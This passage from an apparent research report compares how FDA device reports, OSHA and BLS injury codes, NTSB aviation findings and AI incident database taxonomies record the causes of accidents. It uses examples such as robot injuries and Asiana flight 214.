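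Another case from Babic and colleagues is less clear. A HeartFlow heart analysis gave a negative result for a patient who later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The company traced the false negative to an analyst's mistake, not the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong event type because the device did not cause the harm. But federal rules count user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury, so the classification is defensible. The event type does not record the analyst's part in the error. Babic and colleagues do not analyse the device problem codes, which might have separated some use errors from malfunctions.

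In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did use those codes. They checked which of the 27 device problem categories appeared for each of 903 AI devices, in MAUDE or in safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices. The recalls included 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, compared with 31 of the other 872. They also included 9 of the 18 devices with the code for insufficient information, compared with 34 of the other 885.

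Even vague codes may be worth a regulator's attention. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a usage problem roughly tripled the rate of recall, as did insufficient information. Both estimates are very uncertain, and their 95 per cent intervals are consistent with no effect. The claim in the paper's summary that use-related problems "most often triggered recalls" goes further than the data. The study recorded whether anyone had ever reported a problem with a device, not why the manufacturer recalled it, and some reports may have come after the recall. A widely used device also has more chances both to be given a code and to be recalled.

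Even perfect coding would miss some failures of AI devices, because they do not show up in any single event. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of disease at 80 per cent. If the patient is healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, since its estimate left a 20 per cent chance of that outcome. But if it gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its probabilities are badly wrong. A device can also become less accurate when a hospital uses it on patients unlike those in its training data. To detect either problem, someone has to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients, including unharmed patients, about whom nobody would file a report.

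## How workplace injury records code causes

The main US system for coding workplace injuries is the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System (OIICS), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) developed in 1992 for its own surveys. Safety agencies, researchers and workers' compensation programmes have since adopted it. OIICS starts from an injured worker rather than from a product, as FDA's codes do. It records a machine only as something that injured the worker or contributed to the injury.

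### Five overlapping collections

| Collection | Who describes the injury | What it covers | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' injury logs | Employers | Injuries and illnesses at workplaces that meet OSHA's size and industry criteria | OIICS, broad values only |
| Severe injury reports | Employers | Amputations, hospital admissions and lost eyes | OIICS |
| Investigation summaries | OSHA staff | Deaths and catastrophes that OSHA inspected | OSHA's own lists |
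| Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses | Employers in a BLS sample | Non-fatal injuries and illnesses | OIICS |
| Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries | BLS and the states, from documents such as death certificates | Fatal injuries | OIICS |

A factory worker in Texas who loses a finger may appear in the employer's log, in a severe injury report and in the BLS survey. Adding the three together will therefore count some injuries more than once.

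Some employers have had to submit details of individual cases from their logs since 2024, according to OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data*. They answer questions such as what the employee was doing just before the incident, what happened, and what object or substance directly harmed the employee. A BLS program then assigns OIICS codes based on the answers, as OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Case Detail Data Dictionary* (2026) explains. Full codes can have four digits, but the program assigns only two-digit codes, and only the 203 (out of 289) that have subdivisions. A blank field for a contributing object can therefore mean that there was no such object, that the employer wrote too little, or that the program never assigns the right code.

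OSHA's *Severe Injury Reports* go back to January 2015. They leave out deaths and cover only employers under federal enforcement, who employ about half of US workers by OSHA's estimate. OSHA writes its *Fatality and Catastrophe Investigation Summaries* after inspecting a fatality or catastrophe. OSHA says these summaries generally include the events that led to the incident and its causal factors, so they come closest of the five collections to an accident investigator's report.

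### What OIICS records

The current version of OIICS is 3.01, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Injury and Illness Classification (OIICS) Manual*. Its "nature" code records the injury itself, such as a fracture, and "part of body" records its site. "Event or exposure" records how the injury came about, such as a fall. "Source" records the person or thing that most directly harmed the worker, and "secondary source" records something else that contributed. OIICS also has codes for the worker's activity and the location.

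The first four fields describe how energy reached a body. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has explained "source" with the example of a falling brick that cuts a worker's head. The brick carries the energy, the blow delivers it, and the cut is the damage. The brick may have fallen because the scaffold had no board along its edge, but those four fields have no place to record a missing board.

Coders could record it as the secondary source, at least since BLS revised the system for data from 2023 onwards. They now use that field for contributing factors, including environmental conditions, specific machine parts and safety measures that failed. BLS redesigned one division of the source list for this purpose, and its new entries include engineering controls and "Autonomous or robotic system failure". Judging by its title, the robot entry would not fit a robot that carried out its program correctly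 while somebody stood in the way. BLS also added some codes for combinations of sources, but when none of them applies, the coder still has to pick one contributing factor and drop the rest.

BLS treats the 2023 data as a break from earlier years. OSHA's injury logs still use the older version, 2.01, so a 2024 injury may have version 2.01 codes in the log and newer codes in the BLS survey.

### Choosing between several objects

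*Coding Selection Rules*, from the US public health agency CDC, explains how to choose a source under version 2.01. The coder first chooses the event, which determines what counts as the source. If several events apply, the coder chooses whichever comes first in this order: violence, transport incidents, fires and explosions, falls, exposure to harmful substances, contact with objects, and overexertion.

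| Event | Example | Source | Secondary source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | A robber shoots a shop clerk | Robber | Handgun |
| Transport incident | A worker's lorry collides with a van | Lorry | Van |
| Fall on the same level | A worker slips on ice in a car park | Car park | Ice |
| Fall to a lower level | A roof truss gives way under a worker | Roof truss | None |
| Contact with objects | A box falls from a forklift onto a worker | Box | Forklift |

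"Source" therefore has no single causal meaning. The robber is responsible for the clerk's wound, the box directly injures the worker, and the car park is just where the worker fell. This affects counts of injuries by source. If a robot knocks a worker off a platform, the platform is the source and the robot is the secondary source, because a fall ranks ahead of contact in the fixed order. BLS recognised the problem, and version 3 has combined codes for falls to a lower level that result from contact or lead to it.

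Sometimes a worker comes into contact with two objects and nobody can tell which one caused the injury. If only one was moving, the coder records that one as the source. For example, if a rolling vehicle throws a worker against a post, the vehicle is the source. If both were moving, or neither was, the coder picks whichever the worker touched last.

When several other objects contributed, the coder prefers powered objects to unpowered ones, moving to stationary, and active to passive. Suppose a box slides off a forklift because the strap is frayed and the floor is wet. The forklift is powered, so it is coded as the secondary source. The strap and the wet floor are not coded, although a safety manager could fix either in an afternoon. The rule is quick and repeatable to apply, but it isn't based on which factor mattered most or which one an employer could change.

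### Human and environmental factors

OSHA's investigation summaries have codes that are closer to an explanation. For each injured person, the summaries have one field for an environmental factor and one for a human factor, according to the Department of Labor's *DOL OSHA Enforcement*.

Huang and Hinze (2003), in *Analysis of Construction Worker Fall Accidents*, used these codes to study 2,741 falls that OSHA investigated between January 1990 and October 2001. More than half involved an environmental factor related to the working surface or site layout. The most common human factor was "misjudgment of hazardous situation", with 916 falls, about a third. "Safety devices removed or inoperative" accounted for 403, and 226 involved missing or inadequate protective clothing and equipment.

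Huang and Hinze present the whole list as human errors, but several values, including a lack of engineering controls (78 falls) and a lack of written work practices (83), describe what an employer failed to provide. A reader who treats the total as workers' mistakes will blame some workers for a missing guardrail. And if a roofer misjudges an edge and has no harness, the inspector can record only one of the two.

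Huang and Hinze concede that "misjudgment" is subjective and difficult to verify. They found that the code made up roughly the same share of cases in most age groups, and suggest that experience may not improve workers' judgment of hazards. But the same pattern would appear if inspectors used the code whenever they found no better explanation, since almost any fall from a roof can be attributed to some misjudgment.

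Both fields still exist. The labordata project's nightly copy of the enforcement data lists 35 values for the environmental field and 20 for the human field. OSHA still publishes new summaries, and its *Accident Search Results* from November 2025 include accidents up to February 2025. Neither source shows how often inspectors fill in the two fields for recent accidents.

### A robot and a safety pole

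OSHA's *Robotics* page describes a case from a 1984 government safety publication. A worker entered an industrial robot's working range to do maintenance, and the robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole. From that description, a coder might fill in the fields like this (in plain words, not official code titles):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Nature | Unspecified injury |
| Part of body | Unspecified |
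| Event | Contact: pinned between a moving and a fixed object |
| Source | Industrial robot |
| Secondary source | Steel safety pole |
| Worker activity | Maintenance |
| Location | Unspecified |
| Environmental factor (OSHA) | Site layout |
| Human factor (OSHA) | Misjudgement, a safety device out of action, or a lockout failure |

The source is clearly the robot, because it was moving and the pole was not. The pole is a reasonable secondary source, but that code would not show whether the pole failed to protect the worker or helped cause the injury. The event is harder to code under version 3, where BLS separates injuries during a machine's normal operation from those during maintenance or malfunction. The worker was there for maintenance, but the robot may have been running normally.

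Each of the three human factors in the table implies a different accident. The worker may have known that the robot was live and expected to stay clear of it. A gate that should have stopped the robot may not have been working. Or nobody may have followed the lockout procedure of cutting a machine's power and locking the switch before anyone works on it. Preventing another such accident requires knowing which of these happened and why the pole stood so close to the robot. The OIICS fields would be much the same in all three accidents, unless the coder chose the gate or the lockout procedure as the secondary source and left out the pole.

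In another case, from an OSHA presentation, a robot completed an automated cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. The codes would again list a robot as the source and contact as the event, but they would not show why the employee was within reach.

As early as the 1970s, a government audit, *How Can Workplace Injuries Be Prevented?*, found that OSHA's coded data lacked the detail to identify accident causes accurately, although its files contained useful information about them. Abdelhamid and Everett argue in *Identifying Root Causes of Construction Accidents* that construction reporting systems identify the type of accident and how it happened, but do not properly identify why. *Identifying Root Causes of Construction Injuries* (1998) proposed that OSHA replace its usual five groups (falls, struck-by, electric shock, caught in or between, and other) with 20 categories and add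 secondary cause codes. The 20 categories would make similar accidents easier to find, but they would still describe how someone was hurt, not why.

### Counting robot injuries

Researchers who study robot injuries have relied heavily on the text of the records. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* began with a keyword search of restricted research files from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries and found 41 deaths in 26 years. A keyword search could easily miss an account written without the expected terms, such as one in which "the arm came down" on a worker.

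Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Fifty-four involved stationary robots and resulted in 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and resulted in 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet. Codes for the nature of an injury and the part of the body affected can supply findings like these. To look for patterns in the accidents, the researchers used thematic analysis. They read the accounts and sorted what they found into themes, starting with some chosen in advance and adding others that emerged from the material.

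Neither count covers all robot injuries in the United States, because the 77 accidents exclude deaths and about half the workforce, and the 41 cases are all deaths. Employers file roughly 10,000 severe injury reports a year, and robot accidents made up about one in a thousand of them. With so few cases, missing a handful because their accounts never mention a robot could noticeably change the result.

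"Robot-related" claims can also include injuries other than being struck by a robot. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* reports that contact with objects and equipment accounted for 57.9 per cent of claims, and overexertion and bodily reaction for 20.6 per cent. A fence may keep a robot from striking a worker, but a worker who strains a shoulder while loading the robot may need a lighter part or a better workstation. About three quarters of the claims involved robotic arms in a workspace shared with people, where a fence may not be an option.

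### What OIICS does well

BLS built OIICS to count injuries, so it is somewhat unfair to fault it for not explaining accidents. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, notes that BLS designs its data to give representative estimates for the whole US workforce, which OSHA's severe injury data cannot do. Coarse, stable codes suit that purpose. In the latest revision, BLS changed the broad event categories as little as possible. It also merged some detailed codes, such as those for prolonged and single exposures, because the source documents seldom contained the information needed to tell them apart.

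Counts can also guide prevention without showing why accidents happened. Huang and Hinze found that most construction falls started less than 30 feet up, and a regulator can respond by inspecting more low roofs. In their study, the height of the fall was more useful than "misjudgment", the code that came closest to an explanation.

The argument is much weaker for new kinds of machine. BLS began its revision in 2018 and planned to publish the first data using the new codes, including the one for robotic system failure, in autumn 2024. A six-year wait is acceptable for better counts of falls from ladders, but factories can install several generations of robots in that time.

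## How accident investigators at the NTSB code causes

NTSB investigators enter the codes for the accidents they study. They did not build the aircraft, employ the crew or write the rules the crew flew under. FDA's codes, by contrast, come mostly from manufacturers, and the codes in OSHA's injury logs are based on an employer's description.

### From wreckage to probable cause

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a separate agency that regulates flying. The NTSB's preliminary report appears within about a week and gives little more than the date, location, operator and type of aircraft. A factual report setting out the evidence follows within a few months. The final report adds the probable cause, which the Board's members vote on in a major investigation. They may also recommend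 that the FAA, manufacturers or airlines make changes, but cannot order them to.

The NTSB publishes the facts separately from its conclusions, so an outsider who doubts the probable cause can check it against the evidence. Readers of a device report can seldom do this, because the manufacturer's summary may be the only public account of its investigation.

The NTSB still depends on others for information. Industry representatives usually take part in major investigations, and *Fly By*, a piece of investigative journalism from the Arnolt Center, questions the agency's independence because of its reliance on outside help. The FAA collects the information on the vast majority of accidents in general aviation (all flying except commercial and military), according to *General Aviation Safety* (2012), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The FAA therefore gathers evidence on accidents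 in which its own oversight may have played a part.

Investigations also vary in depth. In Class 4 investigations, the briefest kind, investigators examine only actions and conditions directly related to the accident, according to NAAA's *NTSB Investigation Process*, a guide from the trade association for agricultural pilots. If few records of small crashes mention a company's training or management, one reason may be that investigators did not examine either.

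### Occurrences and findings

The FAA's *Data Dictionary* shows that the current database has two lists for each aircraft. The first gives the events that made up the accident, called occurrences, in the order they happened. Each occurrence has a phase of flight, such as take-off or initial climb. Investigators mark one as the "defining event", which generally describes the type of accident, such as a hard landing or a mid-air collision.

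Investigators record causes in the second list, which contains findings. A finding code has four levels, from broad to specific, and a modifier that often names the person involved or what went wrong. The broadest level separates the aircraft, personnel, the environment and organisations, and has a further value for causes that investigators could not determine. For example, in the code 02-06-30-40-44, 02 stands for personnel issues, 06 for task performance, 30 for the use of equipment or information, 40 for aircraft control and 44 for the pilot. Another field marks the finding as a cause or a contributing factor. The database does not rank the causes, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

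The NTSB's coding manual contains nearly 4,000 codes, according to *A new approach to modeling aviation accidents*, a Purdue University dissertation. The system includes both a sequence of events and a set of labels that have roles, but it does not connect the two.

An accident at Owls Head, Maine, in November 2012 shows why that matters. A Cessna 172 was accelerating for take-off when it hit a vehicle crossing the runway, which broke the right side of its elevator, the part of the tail that controls pitch. The pilot continued the take-off, and the aircraft stalled, spun and hit the ground. Majumdar, Marais and Rao (2021), in *Analysis of General Aviation Fixed-Wing Aircraft Accidents Involving Inflight Loss of Control*, list the codes:

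| Occurrences, in order | Findings |
|---|---|
| Runway incursion (take-off) | Incorrect action performance: pilot |
| Collision during take-off or landing (take-off) | Pitch control: not attained or maintained |
| Loss of control in flight (initial climb) | Lack of action: airport personnel |
| Collision with terrain or object (uncontrolled descent) | Light condition: contributed to outcome |

The occurrences describe most of what happened, but the findings are much harder to interpret. The airport worker's lack of action presumably explains the vehicle on the runway, though the codes don't connect the two. The pilot's incorrect action could have come before or after the collision. The codes omit the broken elevator, so a reader could blame the loss of pitch control on poor flying when the controls were damaged.

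Codes also leave out explanations that investigators considered and rejected. The NTSB (2025) attributed one crash to a pitch trim problem that investigators could not identify from the available evidence. The pilot had manoeuvred abruptly earlier in the flight to avoid another aircraft, and investigators checked whether this was related. The flight track showed the aircraft stayed in its holding pattern for another eight miles after the near miss. The finding code, "Stabilizer control system - Unknown/Not determined", conveys the uncertainty well, but the reasoning about the near miss appears only in the report's text.

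### What changed in 2008

Under the older system, investigators chose from 54 occurrence codes and numbered the ones they chose in sequence. The NTSB's *Annual Review of Aircraft Accident Data* (2008) illustrates this with a 2004 skydiving accident. A parachute opened while its wearer was leaving the aircraft, and it caught on the landing gear. The aircraft went into an inverted spin, the pilot and the other parachutists jumped, and the trapped parachutist died in the crash. Investigators coded four occurrences: "miscellaneous/other", loss of control in cruise, loss of control in an uncontrolled descent, and collision with terrain.

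The NTSB's statistics grouped accidents by their first occurrence, which it called the first observable link in the chain, so the skydiving accident counted as "miscellaneous/other". In 2008, after an effort to align its categories with international standards, the NTSB introduced a new structure. An investigator can now choose the loss of control as the defining event, wherever it comes in the sequence. An FAA (2021) review lists the most common defining events by codes from CICTT, an international team that maintains a common aviation vocabulary.

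After the change, the database still recorded the order of occurrences but no longer linked findings to them. IO-Aero's *Data Sources*, the documentation of a software project that reuses the database, shows that each row in the old findings table belonged to an event, an aircraft and a numbered occurrence, while rows in the new table belong only to an event and an aircraft. Under the old layout, the Maine investigators could have attached the airport worker's inaction to the runway incursion and the pilot's action to a later step. This would have narrowed the range of possible causal graphs without specifying one.

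The change also made accident statistics from before and after it hard to compare. An NTSB expert told GAO that it would be inappropriate to apply the new cause codes to earlier accidents. Majumdar and colleagues show the problem in accidents where a small aeroplane went out of control in flight. Stalls and spins appeared in 41.7 per cent of the records for 1999–2008 but only 22.3 per cent of those for 2009–2017. The drop may reflect the coding change rather than pilots getting better at avoiding stalls, because the old system had two finding codes for stalls and the new one has only an occurrence code. Weather also disappeared from the ten most common contributing factors, which Majumdar and colleagues attribute to the NTSB's tendency after 2008 to mark it as a cause.

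More codes did not always produce better explanations. In the later period, the most common cause coded for these accidents was "Aircraft control – Pilot", at 59.4 per cent, which restates that the pilot lost control without explaining why.

Majumdar and colleagues try to repair the records by translating the codes into states, such as a disoriented pilot, and triggers that move the flight from one state to another. The translation added 1,214 accidents to the 4,512 that had an explicit code for loss of control in flight. They also infer missing triggers by rule. If control was lost, a crash followed and no code mentions a poor attempt at recovery, they infer that recovery was impossible. About 95 per cent of the accidents had no code for how the loss of control led to the crash. If an investigator left out a poor attempt, the rule would wrongly classify recovery as impossible, so the inferred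 triggers are better treated as hypotheses to check against the narratives.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by the South Korean airline Asiana struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The aircraft had been too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected an automatic mode that made the aircraft start to climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. With those settings, the autothrottle stopped controlling airspeed, as Boeing had designed it to do, and the crew did not notice. The aircraft sank below the correct path and slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed, and the pilots tried to abandon the landing too late.

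The NTSB found no mechanical failure. Its probable cause statement lists four causes and five contributing factors. The table paraphrases each one and shows how a coder might enter it as a finding. These findings are in plain words and are not the NTSB's own entries.

| Probable cause statement | Possible finding | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The crew mismanaged the descent | Aircraft: descent path not maintained | Cause |
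| The pilot flying unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control | Personnel: use of equipment, pilot | Cause |
| The crew monitored airspeed inadequately | Personnel: monitoring, flight crew | Cause |
| The crew delayed a go-around after realising they were too low and slow | Personnel: delayed action, flight crew | Cause |
| Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training inadequately described complex automation, which made mode errors more likely | Organisation: documentation, manufacturer; training, airline | Factor |
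| The crew did not follow standard communication and coordination when using the automation | Personnel: communication, flight crew | Factor |
| The pilot flying had too little training in visual approaches | Personnel: training, pilot | Factor |
| The instructor pilot supervised inadequately | Personnel: supervision, instructor | Factor |
| Fatigue probably degraded the crew's performance | Personnel: fatigue, flight crew | Factor |

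The prose contains several causal links that the coded findings omit. It connects poor documentation to mode errors, and fatigue to the crew's performance. It also describes the deactivation as unintentional, whereas "use of equipment, pilot" would equally fit a pilot who forgot to lower the flaps. The crew stopped watching their speed, which they expected the autothrottle to maintain. This was reliance harm, as in the Tempe and Tesla crashes that the NTSB later investigated. A researcher could find "use of equipment" and "monitoring" in the codes without learning about this reliance.

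The codes at least let a researcher count how often "delayed action" and "fatigue" occur together across thousands of accidents. But few accidents have prose as full as Asiana's to supplement the codes. In 2017, the text for 105 loss-of-control accidents averaged 449 words, according to Majumdar and colleagues.

The most direct engineering remedy appears in the NTSB's recommendations, but not in the statement or the findings in the table. The NTSB asked Boeing to develop and evaluate a change to the automatic flight controls of its wide-body aircraft that would help keep them from flying too slowly or too low. A researcher looking for design problems would therefore need to search the recommendations as well as the causes.

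A probable cause explains the accident, but not necessarily each death. The county coroner concluded that a rescue vehicle had killed one of the three passengers, who was lying outside the wreckage. This was harm from a protective mechanism within a larger accident, and the NTSB did not include it in the probable cause statement.

### Reports from flights that landed safely

If the Asiana crew had noticed their falling speed half a minute earlier, they would probably have landed safely, and the NTSB might never have learned of the flight. GAO left incidents out of its study because nobody has to report the less serious ones, so no database reliably covers them all.

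NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts reports of any safety problem from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA removes their names before publishing a report. If someone promptly reports an unintentional violation, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, though accidents and crimes are excluded. Because NASA runs the system, people do not have to report their violations directly to the FAA, their regulator.

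Reporters can describe things that leave no trace in wreckage or flight data, such as a misleading display or a mistake that a colleague caught. They can also explain what they thought the automation was doing, which investigators have to reconstruct if the crew died. An ASRS coding form gives four options for a component problem: "Design", "Failed", "Improperly Operated" and "Malfunctioning". "Design" would suit an autothrottle that worked as its maker intended but confused the crew. But NASA does not investigate as the NTSB does, so an ASRS report usually remains one person's account.

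Like MAUDE counts, ASRS counts cannot give rates, in this case because people choose whether to report. Suppose 1,000 crews select the wrong mode in one year and 10 per cent of them report it, so NASA receives 100 reports. After a widely publicised crash, crews become more careful and only 500 make the mistake the next year, but 40 per cent of them report it. NASA then receives 200 reports, twice as many, although the number of mistakes has halved. Because reporting offers protection from penalties, people are also more likely to report events that might get them into trouble than equally dangerous ones that would not.

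The NTSB's accident counts are far more complete, but an accident rate also requires a measure of how much people fly. For general aviation, the FAA estimates flight hours from a survey of aircraft owners, and GAO criticises the survey's methods. Amateur-built aeroplanes accounted for 21 per cent of fatal accidents from 1999 to 2010 but only 4 per cent of estimated flight hours. Survey error alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it could explain smaller differences between types of aircraft.

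### The dispute over probable cause

Air safety investigators have argued about the probable cause statement for decades. Robert MacIntosh of the NTSB reviewed the dispute in the magazine of the investigators' professional society, ISASI (2010), giving his own view and not the agency's. Tom Davis wrote in 1979 that there is no single probable cause, "only a multitude of probable causes". Aage Roed, a Swedish investigator, found that the single causes in his own reports were often useless for preventing accidents. Jerry Lederer, a founding figure in aviation safety, suggested replacing probable cause with findings, significant factors and recommendations.

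The objection to a single cause applies less to the NTSB's current practice. GAO found that, of 2,801 general aviation accidents from 2008 to 2010 for which investigators determined a cause, 71 per cent had more than one. But the causes listed can still mostly involve the people closest to the crash. In the Asiana statement, all four causes concern the crew's performance, while Boeing's documentation and the airline's training are contributing factors.

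MacIntosh defends cause statements mainly because the public expects them. If the official report doesn't name a cause, manufacturers, airlines and lawyers will each offer one that suits them. A stated cause can also help a safety recommendation overcome financial and political resistance. Both arguments are plausible, but MacIntosh gives no example of either problem from Australia, where investigators had stopped using the word "cause" in 2006.

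Investigators can state a cause in words that assign less blame. MacIntosh quotes ICAO guidance that prefers "aircraft crossed the threshold 16 knots above Vref" (the reference landing speed) to "the flight crew's mismanagement of final approach airspeed". Eleven years after ICAO published that advice, the NTSB began its Asiana statement with the crew's "mismanagement" of the descent. ICAO's preferred wording leaves out why the aircraft was too fast, so an investigator who uses it has to explain that elsewhere.

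Federal law prohibits using the NTSB's probable cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, according to the FAA. The RAND study found that litigants still use it as a guide. The NTSB could not simply follow Australia's example, because the law also requires it to determine a probable cause.

In May 2026, the NTSB added findings to its public accident dashboard, which lets users filter accidents by defining event and phase of flight (NTSB, 2026). Whether a finding is coded as a cause or a contributing factor can greatly affect the results of such a search. With the findings suggested for Asiana, a count of causes alone would show only crew error, while one that included contributing factors would also show the manufacturer's documentation and the airline's training.

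## How AI incident databases code causes

The people who code incidents for the AI Incident Database (AIID) work mostly from news stories and lack the first-hand evidence that NTSB investigators have. They also have no official list of causes, and one incident can have codes from several classification schemes, which the AIID calls taxonomies.

### Several schemes on one record

In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) announced the AI Incident Database's first classification scheme and explained why more would follow. McGregor wrote that the database offers no "canonical source of truth" and that reasonable people may have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently. The database's *List of taxonomies* now includes three schemes, from CSET, the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) project and MIT. Each scheme's contributors are responsible for it.

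An NTSB record has one official set of findings, so a researcher who disagrees with them has to publish the alternative elsewhere. The AIID can include the alternative alongside the original. The drawback is that nobody has to apply a coding scheme to every incident, and Sidhu and colleagues found that no scheme covers the whole database. They still see nothing wrong with having several schemes, since each answers a different question.

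The coverage figures come from different dates. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted the incidents with CSET and GMF codes when the database held just over 750 incidents. The count for MIT's scheme comes from the database's *MIT* page.

| Scheme | Who codes | Incidents coded |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | CSET, with Georgetown students | Every incident in the database in July 2021 |
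| CSET, second edition | Two CSET annotators per incident | 214 by 2024 |
| GMF | Experts in machine learning and AI safety | 188 by 2024 |
| MIT | A language model | 869 by May 2025 |

CSET gives a higher total for its second edition, nearly 300 incidents coded between June 2022 and June 2024, and has since stopped coding. The database passed 1,200 incidents in 2025, according to CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. Even by CSET's count, its codes cover less than a quarter of the database, and that share falls as new incidents are added.

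MIT's scheme comes closest to full coverage. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes running a language model over the entire AIID dataset. But 279 of the database's 1,200 incidents were new in 2025, so it must have held more than 920 at the start of that year. That is at least 50 more than had MIT codes in May.

These gaps matter most to anyone combining schemes. For example, to study how often poor training data caused unintended harm, a researcher needs a GMF code for the failure and an MIT code for the intent. The answer can cover only incidents that have both codes, and there were at most 188 of those in 2024.

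### CSET's harm framework

CSET designed the second edition of its taxonomy mainly to identify harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, an incident counts as AI harm only if an entity experienced a harm event or issue that can be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. In the database, 59 of the 82 coded incidents in information and communication met this definition.

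The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists several dozen fields, which fall into five groups:

| Group | What annotators record |
|---|---|
| Setting | Date, place, sector, whether it was a test, any abnormal operating conditions |
| Harm | Tangible or intangible harm, deaths, injuries, violations of rights, discrimination |
| Harmed party | Whether a specific entity or a describable group suffered the harm |
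| AI system | Task, methods, data inputs, physical form |
| Part in the harm | Link to the outcome, autonomy, intent, interaction with another AI |

Only the last group concerns cause. Annotators code the link to the outcome as "yes" if the technology's behaviour can be directly linked to the harm and the harm "may not have occurred" had the technology acted differently. This is looser than the AIID's own but-for test, which concerns what would probably have happened. Annotators who are unsure can answer "maybe".

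Autonomy has three levels. At level 1 the system operates without simultaneous human oversight. At level 2 a person watches and can override it, and at level 3 it gives information to a person who makes the decision. Level 3 therefore records that a person was involved, but not what that person did. A case would be level 3 whether a doctor carefully checked a suggested diagnosis or accepted it without reading it.

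The intent field records whether somebody developed or deployed the system to do harm and, if so, whether the harm was the expected one.

CSET's first edition went further into causes. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page includes a field for "causative factors within AI system", with three substantive values:

- Specification: the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really wanted (45 incidents).
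- Robustness: the system operated unsafely because of its surroundings or the inputs it received (35).
- Assurance: nobody could adequately monitor or control the system while it ran (16).

Annotators chose "unknown/unclear" for 22 incidents. They could pick more than one value per incident, so the counts add up to more than the roughly 100 incidents in that edition.

The second edition has no such field. One of CSET's aims for it was to reduce variation between annotators, who probably agree more easily about harm than about a system's failings. In *Adding structure to AI Harm*, CSET expects users to adapt the framework to their own interests and the limits of their data, so a user with better evidence could add causes back to the framework.

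### Goals, Methods and Failures

GMF is the only one of the three current schemes that records the technical causes of a failure. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, divide its codes into three lists. The first covers the system's goal, such as translation. The second covers the technology used to build it, such as a transformer (the neural network design behind today's chatbots). The third covers the technical failure, such as "concept drift", in which the world changes and what a model has learned no longer holds.

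Annotators label every code "known" or "potential". According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known failure "almost certainly contributes" to what went wrong and a potential one "probably contributes". Annotators also attach passages from the reports and explain their reasoning.

They work from what reporters usually know towards what reporters seldom know:

1. Read the goal, G, from the incident reports, I.
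2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal and note the technologies coded for them, M_H.
3. Choose likely technologies, M, using the reports, the goal, those earlier codes and the technical community's knowledge, T. Pittaras and McGregor write this as M | I, G, M_H, T, where the bar means "given".
4. Search again with the chosen technologies, and use the failures coded for similar incidents to choose likely failures, F.

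This is a sensible way to use thin evidence, but it is partly circular. Suppose annotators code three mistranslations as "limited training data" on little evidence. Whoever codes a fourth will see that label on all three and be more inclined to choose it. Someone who downloads the totals then sees four incidents that seem to confirm one another. Readers could discover the problem from the "potential" marks and the written reasoning, but only if they opened the records.

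In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor report, 51 per cent of the codes were only "potential", and each incident had an average of 3.78 failure codes. Failures in the same incident can be connected. Pittaras and McGregor mention a system with "distributional bias" that nobody can diagnose or fix because of the system's "lack of transparency". GMF lists these two labels side by side without recording the causal link between them.

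By July 2026, the most common known failures were "generalization failure" (68 incidents), "unsafe exposure or access" (47), "lack of transparency" (42), "distributional bias" (39) and "misinformation generation hazard" (36). The last code explains very little. If a chatbot spreads a falsehood, the code restates the event, as "Aircraft control – Pilot" does when a pilot loses control.

Annotators can add labels as they code incidents. Sidhu and colleagues warn that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of technologies drawn up before transformers, and adding labels guards against this. But records coded before a label was added won't have it, so they need recoding for trends to mean much.

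GMF is also of little use when a system works well and somebody uses it to make a deepfake. Paeth and colleagues conclude that coders need not apply it to such incidents, so even a complete set of GMF codes would leave out part of the database.

### MIT's causal taxonomy

MIT's scheme has three short causal fields. Researchers developed it to classify risks described in other documents, so its definitions refer to how a source "presents" a risk. The counts cover the 869 incidents with MIT codes.

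| Field | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Who or what is the main cause? | AI 490, human 375, other 4 |
| Intent | Was the outcome expected by whoever pursued the goal? | Unintentional 507, intentional 362 |
| Timing | At what stage did it occur? | After deployment 838, before deployment 31 |

Timing is more useful for distinguishing between risks than between incidents. A risk may lie in how a company trains a model that nobody has used yet, but most harm to the public happens after release, and 96 per cent of the incidents are coded as happening then.

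Entity is a single field for coding cause. "AI" covers the system's own decisions and actions. "Human" covers malicious design and improper use, but also "choosing poor training data". A coder can therefore attribute a biased output to either the AI or a human, depending on how far back they trace its cause.

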